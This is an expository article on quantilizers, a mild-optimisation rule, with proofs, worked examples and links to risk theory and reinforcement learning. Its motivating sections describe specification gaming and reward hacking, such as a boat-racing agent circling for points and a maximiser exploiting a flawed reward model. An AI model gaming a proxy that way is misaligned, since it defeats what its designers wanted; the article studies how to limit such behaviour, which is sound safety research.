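# Quantilizers: what can be proved about agents that optimise a flawed goal only mildly

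## What is a quantilizer, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A quantilizer is a decision rule for an artificial agent whose designers cannot write down exactly what they want. The agent has a score for every action, which the designers know is imperfect. It also has a probability distribution over actions that the designers trust, such as the distribution of what a competent person would do in its place. A quantilizer picks at random from the best-scoring part of the trusted distribution, say the top 10%, instead of taking the action with the highest score. The agent gives up some score, but its designers can prove a limit on how much harm the errors in the score will do on average.

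Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI, proposed the rule in an online post. The post appeared on 28 September 2015, according to the *Quantilization* index page on LessWrong, a discussion forum. A second post, in January 2016, presented quantilizers as a way to avoid Goodhart's law. Taylor's paper, *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, was then presented at a workshop of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), held in Phoenix on 13 February 2016 according to the bibliographic database dblp.

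### Why maximising an imperfect score goes wrong

The usual model of an ideal agent is a maximiser, which calculates the expected utility of every available action and takes the action with the highest. In her paper's abstract, which appears in MIRI's announcement *New paper: "Quantilizers"*, Taylor imagines a maximiser tasked with making money on the stock market. Its utility function counts only money, so it includes no penalty for crashing the market. If the most profitable plan available would cause a crash, the maximiser takes it. A less capable trading program with the same utility function might never find such a plan, and its owners could run it for years without noticing the missing penalty.

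The *proxy utility*, U, is the score available to the agent, in this case money. The *true utility*, V, is what the designers want, presumably money without a wrecked market. The agent cannot see V.

Small versions of the problem are common in machine learning. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) lists several. A program trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners raised its score by going in a small circle to hit the same boost repeatedly, and never finished the race. Simulated creatures selected for walking speed evolved large legs and fell over, which counted as moving fast.

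The general problem is older than these systems. In a 1975 article on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once someone relies on them to control the outcome. Goodhart's law is now the standard name for what happens when a measure that used to track a goal stops tracking it once someone optimises the measure.

A proxy can diverge from the goal in more than one way. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) starts with the mildest, regression to the mean. A coach who picks a basketball team by height alone will probably get better players than one who picks at random, but the team will disappoint anyone who expected skill to rise in step with height. An estimate of skill that allows for the noise in this proxy removes the disappointment. What the paper calls extremal Goodhart is harder to deal with. The proxy tracks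 the goal well over the ordinary range of actions, so weak optimisation may not reveal a problem, but strong optimisation pushes the agent out of that range, to actions where the relationship no longer holds.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example. A language model has three possible answers to a prompt. It gives two of them 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, while a flawed reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The reward is informative on the model's ordinary output, since it ranks the two common answers correctly. But a maximiser of the reward always gives the rare third answer, which lowers average acceptability from about 0.74 to 0.4.

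Maximising a proxy does not always end this way. The outcome depends largely on the tails of the distributions of the true goal and the error, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. According to the results collected in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), if the true goal has a heavier tail than the error, a very high score mostly reflects real quality and further optimisation keeps helping. As the error's tail grows heavier, very high scores increasingly reflect error, and optimisation becomes useless and eventually harmful. Earlier analyses mostly assumed that the size of the error is statistically independent of the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption and still finds an example of harmful over-optimisation, with a light-tailed goal and a heavy-tailed error. A designer who knew the tails could therefore decide whether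 maximising was safe, but there is least data about extreme values.

A Bayesian agent could in principle handle all of this by holding a prior over how its score might fail and marking down suspicious actions. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that a prior deserves so much trust, because a powerful search will find proposals that look good according to that prior. Quantilizers come from a different approach, which doesn't require an estimate of where the errors are.

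### Mild optimisation and satisficing

If a strong search finds the errors in a goal, one remedy is to search less hard. AI safety researchers use the term *mild optimisation* for deliberately limiting how hard an agent pursues a goal, so as to limit the harm from errors in that goal.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives some formal support for the idea. It proves that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy does worse than one that ignores the proxy altogether, unless the designers have specified the proxy in astronomical detail. A companion result, called Goldilocks' Law, shows that the same crude proxy becomes useful again once the agent's capabilities are sufficiently constrained. The constraint keeps the agent's choices close to a reference distribution, and a quantilizer does something similar.

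The simplest way to search less hard is to stop at "good enough". Herbert Simon named this strategy *satisficing* in 1956. A satisficer has a threshold and accepts any action that reaches it. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) gives the example of an agent with a target of nine paperclips, which accepts being 90% sure of having made ten. An agent that maximises a utility function with a ceiling would instead keep recounting its paperclips, because each recount makes it slightly more certain that it has reached the ceiling.

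Satisficing is less safe than it sounds because a threshold excludes only low scores. An action that clears it by an enormous margin is as acceptable as one that barely passes, even though we would expect to find errors in U at such high scores. A reader of Armstrong's post pointed out that the paperclip satisficer would accept a gamble with one chance in 10<sup>100</sup> of producing 10<sup>101</sup> paperclips, since the expected number is ten.

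The rule also leaves open which of the acceptable actions the agent will take. That depends on details such as the order in which the program examines them. A satisficing stock trader might buy an index fund or crash the market, and both would count as correct behaviour. Armstrong argues that it might even turn itself into a maximiser. MIRI describes quantilization as a formalisation of satisficing, and the formalisation adds a definite probability for every acceptable action.

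### The definition

Those probabilities come from the *base distribution*, γ (gamma), a probability distribution over actions that the designers trust to be fairly safe. Taylor suggests weighting each action by how likely a human would be to take it. The designers also choose a *quantile parameter*, q, between 0 and 1. A q-quantilizer ranks actions by proxy utility, then samples from the top q fraction of γ.

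To state this exactly, let U(a) be the expected proxy utility of action a. Let t be the lowest threshold for which an action drawn from γ has a probability of at most q of scoring above t. (For q = 1, t is the lowest score of any action in γ.) Write G for the probability under γ of scoring strictly above t, and T for the probability of scoring exactly t. The quantilizer then takes action a with probability

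- γ(a)/q, if U(a) > t;
- (γ(a)/q) × (q − G)/T, if U(a) = t;
- 0, if U(a) < t.

The quantilizer multiplies the probability of every action above the threshold by 1/q, so these actions keep their relative odds from γ. Actions exactly at the threshold share the remaining probability in proportion to γ. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) treats ties the same way, while Taylor's 2016 paper, as Carey notes, allows any order among tied actions. Under both conventions, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under γ. Taylor's guarantee that expected harm from errors in the score also grows by a factor of at most 1/q depends on that cap, so it holds under either convention.

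In the three-answer example, suppose γ is the language model's ordinary output and q = 0.5. The third answer has the highest reward, so its probability doubles from 0.02 to 0.04. The first answer ranks next and fills the rest of the top half, so it gets the remaining 0.96. The second answer drops out. Expected acceptability is 0.88, against 0.74 for the ordinary output and 0.4 for the maximiser. It is higher than for the ordinary output, even though the bad third answer is now twice as common, because the quantilizer no longer gives the mediocre second answer, which used to appear half the time.

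At q = 1, a quantilizer samples from γ itself, so it simply imitates. As q approaches 0, it picks the highest-scoring action among those to which γ gives nonzero probability. MIRI describes values in between as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. It gives the example of a system whose goal is to reduce cancer rates. One way to do this is to make some other fatal disease more common, so that fewer people live long enough to get cancer, and a badly specified U might rank that plan very highly. But people rarely choose such plans, so γ gives it a tiny probability, and a quantilizer with a moderate q will seldom choose it.

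### Hidden cost

Any statement about how safe this is needs a measure of the errors in U. The *hidden cost* of an action, c, is the amount by which the proxy overstates its true utility:

c(a) = max(0, U(a) − V(a)).

It is never negative. An action that is better than its score has a hidden cost of zero.

The designers don't need to know the hidden cost of any particular action, only an upper bound, k, on the *average* hidden cost of actions drawn from γ. If γ describes human behaviour, this bound is a claim about how often people do things that score well but are harmful, and how harmful those things are. Carey explains in *When to use quantilization* (2019) that such a claim can be reasonable because a teacher writing down a goal may forget to mention some possible failures, but should not leave out the mistakes that he or she often makes.

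Demski and Garrabrant compare γ to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. Someone who picks at random will almost certainly get a good apple without inspecting any, but someone who searches for the apple that scores best on a faulty test may get the rotten one every time.

### An example with one hundred plans

This example illustrates much of the theory. An agent has to choose one of 100 plans, each with a probability of 1% under γ. The plans are numbered by their proxy scores, from 1 to 100. For plans 1 to 99, the score is accurate, so U and V agree and the hidden cost is zero. Plan 100 has a hidden cost of 200. Its proxy utility is 100 but its true utility is −100, which makes it by far the worst plan.

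The agent sees the scores and γ but not the loss, and its designers do not know which plan carries the loss, so they cannot just tell the agent to skip the top plan. The loss could just as well be on plan 97, and skipping plan 100 would then achieve nothing. The example puts the loss on plan 100 because that is the worst place for a maximiser.

A maximiser always takes plan 100. An imitator picks one of the 100 plans at random, so it takes plan 100 one time in a hundred, but it is just as likely to take plan 1 or plan 2, which achieve almost nothing.

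A 10% quantilizer draws from plans 91 to 100, with a probability of 10% for each. If plan 90 also scored 91, the two plans tied at the threshold would get 5% each, and plans 92 to 100 would keep their 10% each. With a smaller q, the agent chooses from fewer plans. At q = 5% it draws from the top five, and at q = 1% it always takes plan 100, as a maximiser would.

A satisficer with a threshold of 91 would accept the same ten plans as the 10% quantilizer. But its rule doesn't set the probability of choosing plan 100, which could be anything from zero to one. If the satisficer drew at random from the acceptable plans in proportion to γ, it would be a 10% quantilizer.

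## How much worse than its base distribution can a quantilizer be?

In the hundred-plan example, the 10% quantilizer is ten times as likely as the base distribution, γ, to pick the disastrous plan. Taylor proved that, for any cost that is never negative, the expected cost of a q-quantilizer is at most 1/q times the expected cost of sampling from γ. The limit is therefore 10 times for a 10% quantilizer and 100 times for a 1% quantilizer. The proof is short and uses only arithmetic.

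### No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely

Write Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. The proof starts with a fact about probabilities alone, which Carey calls the quantilizer property:

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q, for every action a.

The definition has separate cases for actions that score above, below and exactly at the threshold t. For an action above the threshold, Q(a) equals γ(a)/q, so the inequality holds. It also holds for an action below the threshold, because Q(a) is zero and γ(a)/q is never negative.

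Each remaining action scores exactly t, and its probability is γ(a)/q multiplied by (q − G)/T, where G is the probability that an action drawn from γ scores above t and T is the probability that it scores exactly t. The inequality holds for these actions if (q − G)/T is at most 1, or equivalently if G + T is at least q.

Suppose that G + T were less than q. An action drawn from γ would then have a probability below q of scoring t or more. With a finite list of actions, one could lower the threshold to just under t without passing any other action's score, and the probability of scoring above it would still be below q. But t is by definition the lowest threshold for which that probability is at most q, so G + T cannot be less than q. (If q = 1, t is the lowest score of any action in γ, so G + T is 1.)

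Carey's own proof is for the version of the rule that orders tied actions arbitrarily. Only one action is then on the boundary. It receives the remaining probability, which is at most γ(a)/q by much the same argument.

The *probability ratio* of an action a is Q(a)/γ(a), or how many times as likely the action is under the agent's rule as under γ. For a q-quantilizer, this ratio is at most 1/q for every action, and the agent never takes an action that has zero probability under γ. When actions are continuous, such as the angle of a steering wheel, the ratio uses probability densities instead, and the same bound holds.

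### From probabilities to costs

Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. To find the quantilizer's expected cost, multiply the cost of each action by its probability and add up the results. Writing E<sub>Q</sub> for an average over the quantilizer's choices and E<sub>γ</sub> for an average over draws from γ,

E<sub>Q</sub>[c] = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q) c(a) = (1/q) E<sub>γ</sub>[c].

The middle inequality applies the cap on probabilities to each action separately. This step requires the cost to be non-negative, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. The last step moves 1/q outside the sum, leaving the average cost of an action drawn from γ.

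The bound holds however good or bad the proxy utility U is. The quantilizer uses U to decide which actions to keep, but the cap on their probabilities is the same whichever ones it keeps. The bound would hold even if an adversary who knew the rule had placed the costs where they do the most damage.

The cost can also be something other than an error in the score. For example, if c(a) is the probability that action a causes a certain kind of accident, the expected cost is the overall probability of that accident. If people doing a job cause such an accident in one task out of 10,000, and γ describes their behaviour accurately, a 10% quantilizer has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one in a single task.

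### From costs to true utility

A limit on costs does not yet tell designers whether the agent is worth running. For that they need a statement about V, which they can get by letting c be the hidden cost, max(0, U − V). The hidden cost is at least U − V for every action, so V is at least U − c. Averaging over the quantilizer's choices and applying the cost bound gives

E<sub>Q</sub>[V] ≥ E<sub>Q</sub>[U] − E<sub>Q</sub>[c] ≥ E<sub>Q</sub>[U] − k/q.

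The left-hand side is the expected true utility, which the designers care about but cannot measure. E<sub>Q</sub>[U] is the average score of the quantilizer's choices, which they can calculate in advance from U and γ. k is their upper bound on the average hidden cost of actions drawn from γ, and dividing it by q allows for the case where the quantilizer has selected exactly the actions with hidden costs. If k is a correct bound, expected true utility cannot fall below the right-hand side. So if doing nothing has a true utility of zero, for instance, the designers know that running the quantilizer is better in expectation whenever E<sub>Q</sub>[U] is greater than k/q.

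The derivation holds regardless of why the score is too high. The designers may have left something out of the goal, or the agent may have wrongly predicted what an action would lead to. Both errors count as hidden cost, provided that U is the number the agent actually uses to rank its actions and that k allows for both kinds of error.

The language-model example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* shows how loose the result can be. Only the third answer has a hidden cost, 0.24, and γ picks that answer 2% of the time, so the average hidden cost under γ is 0.0048. With q = 0.5, the quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most twice that, or 0.0096. Subtracting this from its average reward of about 0.621 guarantees an average acceptability of at least 0.611.

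The actual figure is 0.88. The reward model underrates the best answer. The bound leaves out errors in that direction and still holds, because an action that is better than its score can only raise E<sub>Q</sub>[V]. The maximiser's hidden cost is 0.24, 50 times the average.

### Comparison with imitation

Designers who trust γ could just sample from it. To show that a quantilizer does better, they need the stronger assumption that the proxy never understates V, so U(a) ≥ V(a) for every action a. The hidden cost is then exactly U − V. Let κ (kappa) be the exact average of this cost under γ, whereas k is only an upper bound.

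Under this assumption, the expected true utility of imitation is exactly E<sub>γ</sub>[U] − κ. The quantilizer's is at least E<sub>Q</sub>[U] − κ/q. Subtracting one from the other gives

E<sub>Q</sub>[V] − E<sub>γ</sub>[V] ≥ (E<sub>Q</sub>[U] − E<sub>γ</sub>[U]) − κ(1/q − 1).

The left side is the improvement in true utility over imitation. The first bracket on the right is the gain in score from discarding low-scoring actions, which is never negative. The last term is the largest possible increase in hidden cost. It contains 1/q − 1 instead of 1/q because an imitator already incurs κ, and the term counts only the excess. At q = 1, quantilizing and imitating are the same, so both terms on the right are zero.

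For a 10% quantilizer, 1/q − 1 is 9, so the quantilizer is certain to beat imitation in expectation if it raises the average score by more than nine times the average hidden cost. A 1% quantilizer has to raise it by more than 99 times that cost for the same guarantee. With a smaller gain, the quantilizer may still do better, but this is not guaranteed. Designers who do not know κ can use k instead. Since κ is no larger than k, this can only lower the right-hand side, so the inequality still holds.

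The assumption about understatement is necessary here. Suppose one plan has a very low score but is superb. An imitator would occasionally choose it, but a quantilizer would discard it and so might do worse than the imitator by more than the formula allows. The lower limit of E<sub>Q</sub>[U] − k/q would still hold, because it doesn't depend on how well imitation does.

### The hundred plans in numbers

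Of the hundred plans, only plan 100 has a hidden cost, which is 200. Plan 100 has a probability of 1% under γ, so the average hidden cost under γ is 2.

| Rule | Chance of taking plan 100 | Expected proxy utility | Expected hidden cost | Expected true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 1% | 50.5 | 2 | 48.5 |
| 10% quantilizer | 10% | 95.5 | 20 | 75.5 |
| Maximiser | 100% | 100 | 200 | −100 |

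The quantilizer's expected score is only 4.5 points below the maximiser's, and its expected hidden cost is a tenth as large. Compared with imitation, it gains 45 points of score and incurs 18 more in hidden cost, a net gain of 27. The comparison formula gives the same result: 45 − 2 × 9 = 27.

The expected hidden cost of 20 is exactly ten times the average under γ, so no factor smaller than 1/q can be proved without a further assumption, such as a limit on how large a hidden cost can be. Carey's proof uses the same construction in general form. It assigns a hidden cost of k/γ(a) to an action a that the quantilizer has made exactly 1/q times as likely, and none to every other action. The average under γ is then k, and the quantilizer's expected hidden cost is k/q. The construction requires at least one action above the threshold. If q is so small that the top action alone fills the quantile,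 the factor is lower than 1/q. In the example, a quantilizer with q = 0.5% always takes plan 100, which makes that plan 100 times as likely as under γ, while 1/q is 200.

The expected hidden cost grows by the full factor of 1/q only when all of it lies among the actions that the quantilizer has made 1/q times as likely. If the loss were on plan 50, the 10% quantilizer would never incur it, and its expected true utility would be 95.5. If the score overstated every plan by 2, the expected hidden cost would stay at 2. Both cases are more favourable, but an inflated score itself helps put an action near the top, as it does with plan 100.

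A quantilizer can also do much worse than imitation without violating the theorem. If plan 100 had a hidden cost of 500, the average cost under imitation would be 5, and imitation and the 10% quantilizer would both have an expected true utility of 45.5. With a hidden cost of 1,000, imitation would still get 40.5, but the quantilizer would get −4.5. A larger q would reduce the damage but would also lower the average score.

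### Why a maximiser has no such limit

The maximiser's expected hidden cost in the table is also a multiple of the average, since 200 is 100 times 2. But that multiple depends on how rare the highest-scoring action is under γ, which the designers do not control, so it could be 100 in one problem and a billion in another.

Suppose the agent could choose among a million equally likely plans, and the one with the highest score had a hidden cost of two million and the others had none. The average hidden cost under γ would still be 2, and the 10% quantilizer's expected hidden cost would still be no more than 20, but the maximiser's would be two million. Making the worst plan rarer and proportionally more harmful leaves the average unchanged, so a low average under γ implies very little about the action that a maximiser selects.

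If γ gives an action zero probability, the action's cost does not affect the average, however large that cost is. Carey proves that if a rule has some chance of taking such an action, its expected true utility has no lower limit. When actions form a continuous range, this applies to every rule that picks a single action, because each individual action has zero probability under γ.

The same gap appears in the training of language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward model to people's judgements of a language model's answers, then train the language model to produce answers with a high reward. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the method's statistics, a reward model that predicts well on one distribution of answers does not guarantee good behaviour once training has shifted the language model to another.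 The review lists finding conditions under which a proxy is safe to optimise among the most important open problems in the area. A cap on the probability ratio is one condition that limits the damage. With a cap of 10, the average hidden cost of the new answers is at most ten times that of the old ones. A reward model's accuracy on the old answers therefore still gives some assurance after training, but developers have to make sure that the cap holds.

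### An average, and only as good as k

The theorem limits only the expected cost, and very different risks can have the same expected cost. In the example, the 10% quantilizer has a one in ten chance of choosing the disastrous plan, whose true utility is −100. Suppose the score instead overstated each of the top ten plans by 20 and was accurate for the rest. The average hidden cost under γ would still be 2, and the quantilizer's expected true utility would still be 75.5, but every possible outcome would lie between 71 and 80. The guarantee is the same in both cases, though most designers would strongly prefer the second.

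The bound on the expected hidden cost does limit the probability of large losses. Since the hidden cost is never negative and its expectation is at most k/q, Markov's inequality implies that the chance of it reaching some level x is at most k/(qx). For a loss of 200 in the example, the bound is 2/(0.1 × 200), or 10%, which is the actual chance of taking plan 100. So the quantilizer can make a disaster unlikely, but it cannot exclude one that is possible under γ and has a high score. Designers who are especially worried about disasters could assign them an extremely low true utility, but that would raise the average hidden cost and therefore the k they have to assume.

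The other limitation is that the designers have to supply k. If they believe the average hidden cost is 2 when it is really 20, the 10% quantilizer could have an expected hidden cost of 200, and its expected true utility could be as low as −104.5 instead of 75.5. In general, underestimating the average by one unit can lower the quantilizer's expected true utility by 1/q units.

This mistake is easy to make when some actions are rare and very harmful. Suppose the designers test 100 plans drawn at random from γ, with repeats allowed, and can find out the true utility of each. The probability that plan 100 never turns up is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. In that case they would find no hidden cost and might set k to zero. Then k/q would be zero for every q, and the smallest q available would seem best by the formula, which in this example means always taking plan 100.

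## Does any other rule do better under the same guarantee?

Taylor proved that, of all the rules that keep expected cost within 1/q times the average under γ, a q-quantilizer has the highest expected proxy utility. This gives a reason to quantilize rather than use another rule that stays within the limit, such as imitation, which does so easily, or imitating most of the time and maximising now and then.

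### The proof

Let P be any rule, and write P(a) for the probability that it takes action a. Taylor requires that

E<sub>P</sub>[c] ≤ (1/q) E<sub>γ</sub>[c], for every cost c that is never negative.

Taylor calls this requirement the conservative cost constraint. It has to hold for every possible cost at once, including costs nobody has thought of. The designers don't know the true cost, so a rule that was safe against only some costs would be of little use to them.

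If the cost is 1 for a single action a and 0 for every other action, its expected value is P(a) under the rule and γ(a) under the base distribution, so the constraint becomes P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q. Since a could be any action, every rule that satisfies the constraint obeys the same cap on probabilities as a quantilizer. Every rule that obeys the cap also satisfies the constraint, because the proof of the quantilizer's cost bound used only the cap. The designers can therefore replace the cost constraint with the cap and look for the rule with the highest score under it.

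A rule with the same guarantee can give each action a probability of at most γ(a)/q, and its probabilities must sum to 1. To get the highest average score, it gives the best action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the total reaches 1. The chosen actions then make up a fraction q of γ, so the rule is a q-quantilizer.

To check that nothing beats it, let Q(a) be the quantilizer's probabilities and t its threshold. P and Q each add up to 1, so subtracting t from every score lowers both averages equally and leaves the difference between them unchanged:

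E<sub>Q</sub>[U] − E<sub>P</sub>[U] = Σ (Q(a) − P(a)) (U(a) − t).

No term in this sum is negative. If an action scores above t, Q(a) is already at the cap, so P(a) cannot be larger and neither bracket is negative. If it scores below t, Q(a) is zero, so neither bracket is positive and their product is not negative. If it scores exactly t, the second bracket is zero. The quantilizer's expected score is therefore at least as high as P's. The expected scores are equal only if P and Q differ at most in how they divide probability among the actions that score exactly t.

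The table compares the rules on the hundred plans. Each rule makes its most favoured plan ten times as likely as it is under γ. The average hidden cost is 2, so each rule's expected hidden cost could be as high as 20. The last column subtracts 20 from the expected score.

| Rule | Expected proxy utility | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|
| Draw from plans 91 to 100 (10% quantilizer) | 95.5 | 75.5 |
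| Draw from plans 90 to 99 | 94.5 | 74.5 |
| Make each plan about 11% likelier than the plan one point below it | 91 | 71 |
| Take plan 100 one time in 11, otherwise imitate | 55 | 35 |

Mixing maximisation with imitation leaves most of the increase in probability that the cap allows unused, because it raises the probability of only one plan. The other two rules perform almost as well as the quantilizer. The theorem guarantees that the quantilizer is the best of them, but doesn't guarantee a wide margin.

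Reinforcement learning researchers have reached the same formula while trying to keep training stable. Training proceeds in rounds, and large changes to the agent's behaviour in one round can make it unstable. *Bounded Ratio Reinforcement Learning* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore limits the ratio of each action's new probability to its previous one. If the only limit is an upper one, say 10, the best update in most cases is a 10% quantilizer with the agent's previous behaviour as γ. It multiplies the probability of the top-valued tenth of actions by 10 and sets the rest to zero.

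Their main method also has a lower limit, so the ratio must stay between 1 − ε and 1 + ε for some small ε. The best update then usually raises the ratio to 1 + ε for every action of above-median value and lowers it to 1 − ε for the others. This is the same as following the old behaviour with probability 1 − ε and a 50% quantilizer with probability ε. Ao and colleagues show that proximal policy optimization, one of the most widely used training algorithms, pushes an agent towards roughly this target. But each round starts from the result of the last, so the ratios can multiply, and the agent can end up far from its original behaviour despite the limit on each round.

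### A game against an adversary

Taylor's January 2016 post derives quantilizers from a different starting point. The agent knows U and γ, and that U differs from V by at most k on average over γ. It chooses a rule, and an adversary who has seen the rule then chooses V to minimise the agent's expected true utility. The adversary must keep the average error within k and does not know which action the agent will draw.

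The adversary never sets V above U, since that would use up some of the allowed error and help the agent. All that remains is to decide where to put the hidden cost. Let M be the highest probability ratio of any action under the agent's rule. The adversary does the most damage by putting the whole hidden cost on an action with that ratio, which makes the expected hidden cost Mk. The guaranteed value, meaning the lowest expected true utility the rule can have, is therefore

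E<sub>P</sub>[U] − Mk.

(M is infinite if the rule ever takes an action with zero probability under γ.)

The agent now has to balance its score against M, its rule's maximum ratio. For any rule, the quantilizer with q = 1/M has a score at least as high and a maximum ratio no higher, so its guaranteed value is at least as good. Some quantilizer is therefore always a best reply to the adversary. Carey writes out the proof in this form. Taylor's version also lets the agent do nothing, which has a true utility of zero, so the agent acts only if the best quantilizer's guaranteed value is positive.

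For the hundred plans with k = 2, the best rule is a 20% quantilizer. It draws from plans 81 to 100, so its average score is 90.5, its expected hidden cost is at most 10, and its guaranteed value is 80.5. No rule can guarantee more, because the adversary could lower the true utility of each of those twenty plans to 80.5, leaving no plan above that value. The reductions would be 0.5, 1.5 and so on up to 19.5. They add up to 200, or an average of 2 over the hundred plans, which is exactly what the limit allows.

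The best q depends on k. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the mathematical theory of AI alignment, has pointed out that quantilizers cover the whole trade-off between proxy utility and guaranteed cost. For each limit on the worst-case cost, some quantilizer achieves the highest score available. In the example, lowering q from 50% to 10% raises the expected score from 75.5 to 95.5 and the worst-case hidden cost from 4 to 20. Lowering it further to 1% adds only 4.5 points to the score but raises the worst-case hidden cost to 200. Designers who accept the average-error assumption and care only about these two quantities should therefore all choose a quantilizer, even if they disagree about how much risk to take.

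### The same calculation in finance

Risk managers have long used the quantity that a quantilizer maximises. They apply it to losses and call it *conditional value at risk*, which at the 95% level is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. A quantilizer's expected proxy utility is the same kind of average for gains. For q = 5%, it is the average score of the best 5% of γ.

*Risk and Utility in the Duality Framework of Convex Analysis* (Rockafellar, 2018) surveys the mathematics of such measures and gives an equivalent definition, known as the dual. The conditional value at risk at the 95% level is the highest average loss under any probability distribution that makes no outcome more than 20 times as likely as it was originally. The factor of 20 is 1 divided by the size of the tail, here 5%. For a quantilizer, the factor is 1/q. So the part of Taylor's proof that finds the best rule under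 the cap is a standard result in the theory of risk.

The two fields use the cap for opposite purposes. A risk manager imagines that bad outcomes are up to 20 times as likely as the model implies, and asks how large the average loss would be. An agent chooses its own probabilities, and shifts them towards actions with good scores. The rule for ties also has a counterpart, because the tail average needs a special definition when some outcomes fall exactly on the edge of the tail.

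The connection has a practical use too. A formula in Rockafellar's survey gives the tail average and the threshold together. In the notation for quantilizers, it is

E<sub>Q</sub>[U] = the minimum over C of { C + (1/q) E<sub>γ</sub>[max(0, U − C)] }.

The threshold t is a value of C that attains the minimum. For the 10% quantilizer in the example, t is 90. The ten plans that score above 90 exceed it by 1, 2 and so on up to 10 points, and this excess averages 0.55 over all hundred plans. Multiplying by 10 and adding 90 gives 95.5, as before. Designers with a large sample of actions from γ can therefore estimate both the expected score and the threshold by adjusting only C.

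Conditional value at risk belongs to a class of risk measures that satisfy a few basic axioms, including that doubling every loss doubles the risk. Rockafellar shows that every measure in this class equals the highest average loss over some set of probability distributions. Distributionally robust optimisation studies how to choose the decision with the best worst case over such a set. Taylor's game is similar, but the adversary changes the values of the actions and the agent chooses their probabilities.

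### Why the choice has to be random

A quantilizer may draw a plan that scores 91 when one that scores 99 is available. This looks wasteful, and someone might prefer a rule that finds the single best compromise between a high score and ordinary behaviour. One natural candidate takes the action with the highest value of

U(a) + λ log γ(a),

where the second term is a penalty for being unusual and λ sets its weight.

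This rule always takes a single action, as a maximiser does, so its probability ratio is 1/γ(a) and it does not limit the damage. The ratio is acceptable when the action is common. For an action with a base probability of 50%, it is only 2. But in the example with a million equally likely plans, the penalty is the same for every plan, so the rule always takes the highest-scoring one, with a ratio of one million.

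A larger λ does not solve the problem either. It moves the rule towards the most likely action, but when there are very many actions, even the most likely one can be extremely rare. For example, almost nobody would write the most probable thousand-word essay. Carey's result that single-action rules have no lower limit when actions are continuous therefore covers this rule too, whatever the value of λ.

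The result also depends on how finely the designers describe the options. Suppose an agent chooses how much to spend, and γ is spread evenly over 100 whole-dollar amounts. A rule that always picks one amount has a ratio of 100. If the designers list amounts to the cent instead, the ratio rises to about 10,000, even though the choice is essentially the same. A 10% quantilizer has a ratio of 10 in both cases.

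Carey's objection does not apply to every method that combines a score with imitation. If the penalty applies to the agent's whole probability distribution rather than to a single action, the best rule is usually random. One common penalty is λ times the average logarithm of the probability ratio. The best rule then multiplies γ(a) by e<sup>U(a)/λ</sup> and rescales the results to add up to 1. The third rule in the table, with a guaranteed value of 71, has this form with λ of about 9.5. Its λ had to be tuned to those particular plans to give a maximum ratio of 10, whereas a quantilizer caps the ratio in every problem.

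### Why not cut off the top as well?

If the most dangerous errors are among the highest scores, it seems reasonable to leave out the actions with those scores too. In *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, Altair (2023) asked why an agent should not sample between the 90th and 99th percentiles, or take the action at the 99th.

Under Taylor's assumption, leaving out the highest-scoring plans can only lower the guarantee. The second rule in the table skips plan 100 and draws from plans 90 to 99, and its guaranteed value is one point below the quantilizer's. The adversary can move the loss from plan 100 to plan 99 and still satisfy the assumption, so the agent gives up some score without becoming safer.

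One point is a small difference, though, and designers might gladly accept it. If the loss really is on plan 100, the trimmed rule has an expected true utility of 94.5, compared with 75.5 for the quantilizer. If designers suspect that errors cluster at the very top, they have information that the average-error assumption leaves out, and another rule may be better.

Jeremy Gillen answered Altair along these lines, drawing on his earlier post, *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023). The post replaces each option's single score with a probability distribution over its true utility. It assumes that, for options drawn from γ, the true utilities are not too surprising on average, where surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability density that the distribution assigned to the true value. As in Taylor's game, an adversary picks the worst true utilities that the assumption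 allows.

The adversary now does more damage where the estimates are noisy. Suppose two plans are equally likely under γ and the estimates of their true utility are bell curves. Lowering either plan's true utility from the middle of its curve to two standard deviations below uses up the same amount of surprise. This removes 2 points from a plan with a standard deviation of 1, but 100 points from a plan with a standard deviation of 50. The best rule may therefore drop a plan with a high but very uncertain estimate while keeping plans with lower estimates.

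In toy problems with 40 options, Gillen found numerically that the best rule was often a quantilizer, but in some cases it left out the top options because their estimates were too noisy. The estimates and the limit on the surprise were invented, so the results show that leaving out the top options can be optimal, but not how often it would be. In a real system, the method would also need reliable estimates of uncertainty, especially for unusual actions.

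Better knowledge of the errors could remove the need for randomness as well. In reply to Altair, Gillen considered a case where the score is the true utility plus heavy-tailed noise, and the designers know the distributions of both. The designers could then work out which percentile of the score has the highest expected true utility and always take the action at that percentile. Gillen warned that the best percentile is sometimes very sensitive to small mistakes about the distributions. He was also not fully satisfied with the usual reason for assuming a worst case, that an agent searching for high scores will tend to select errors in its own favour, much as an adversary would.

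Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, set up a similar game in which the true reward must have a given correlation with the proxy over the behaviour of a trusted reference agent. This assumption leads to a different best rule, which depends on an average of the squared probability ratios, not just on the largest ratio. But as in Taylor's game, the adversary can still make the reward arbitrarily bad wherever the reference agent never goes.

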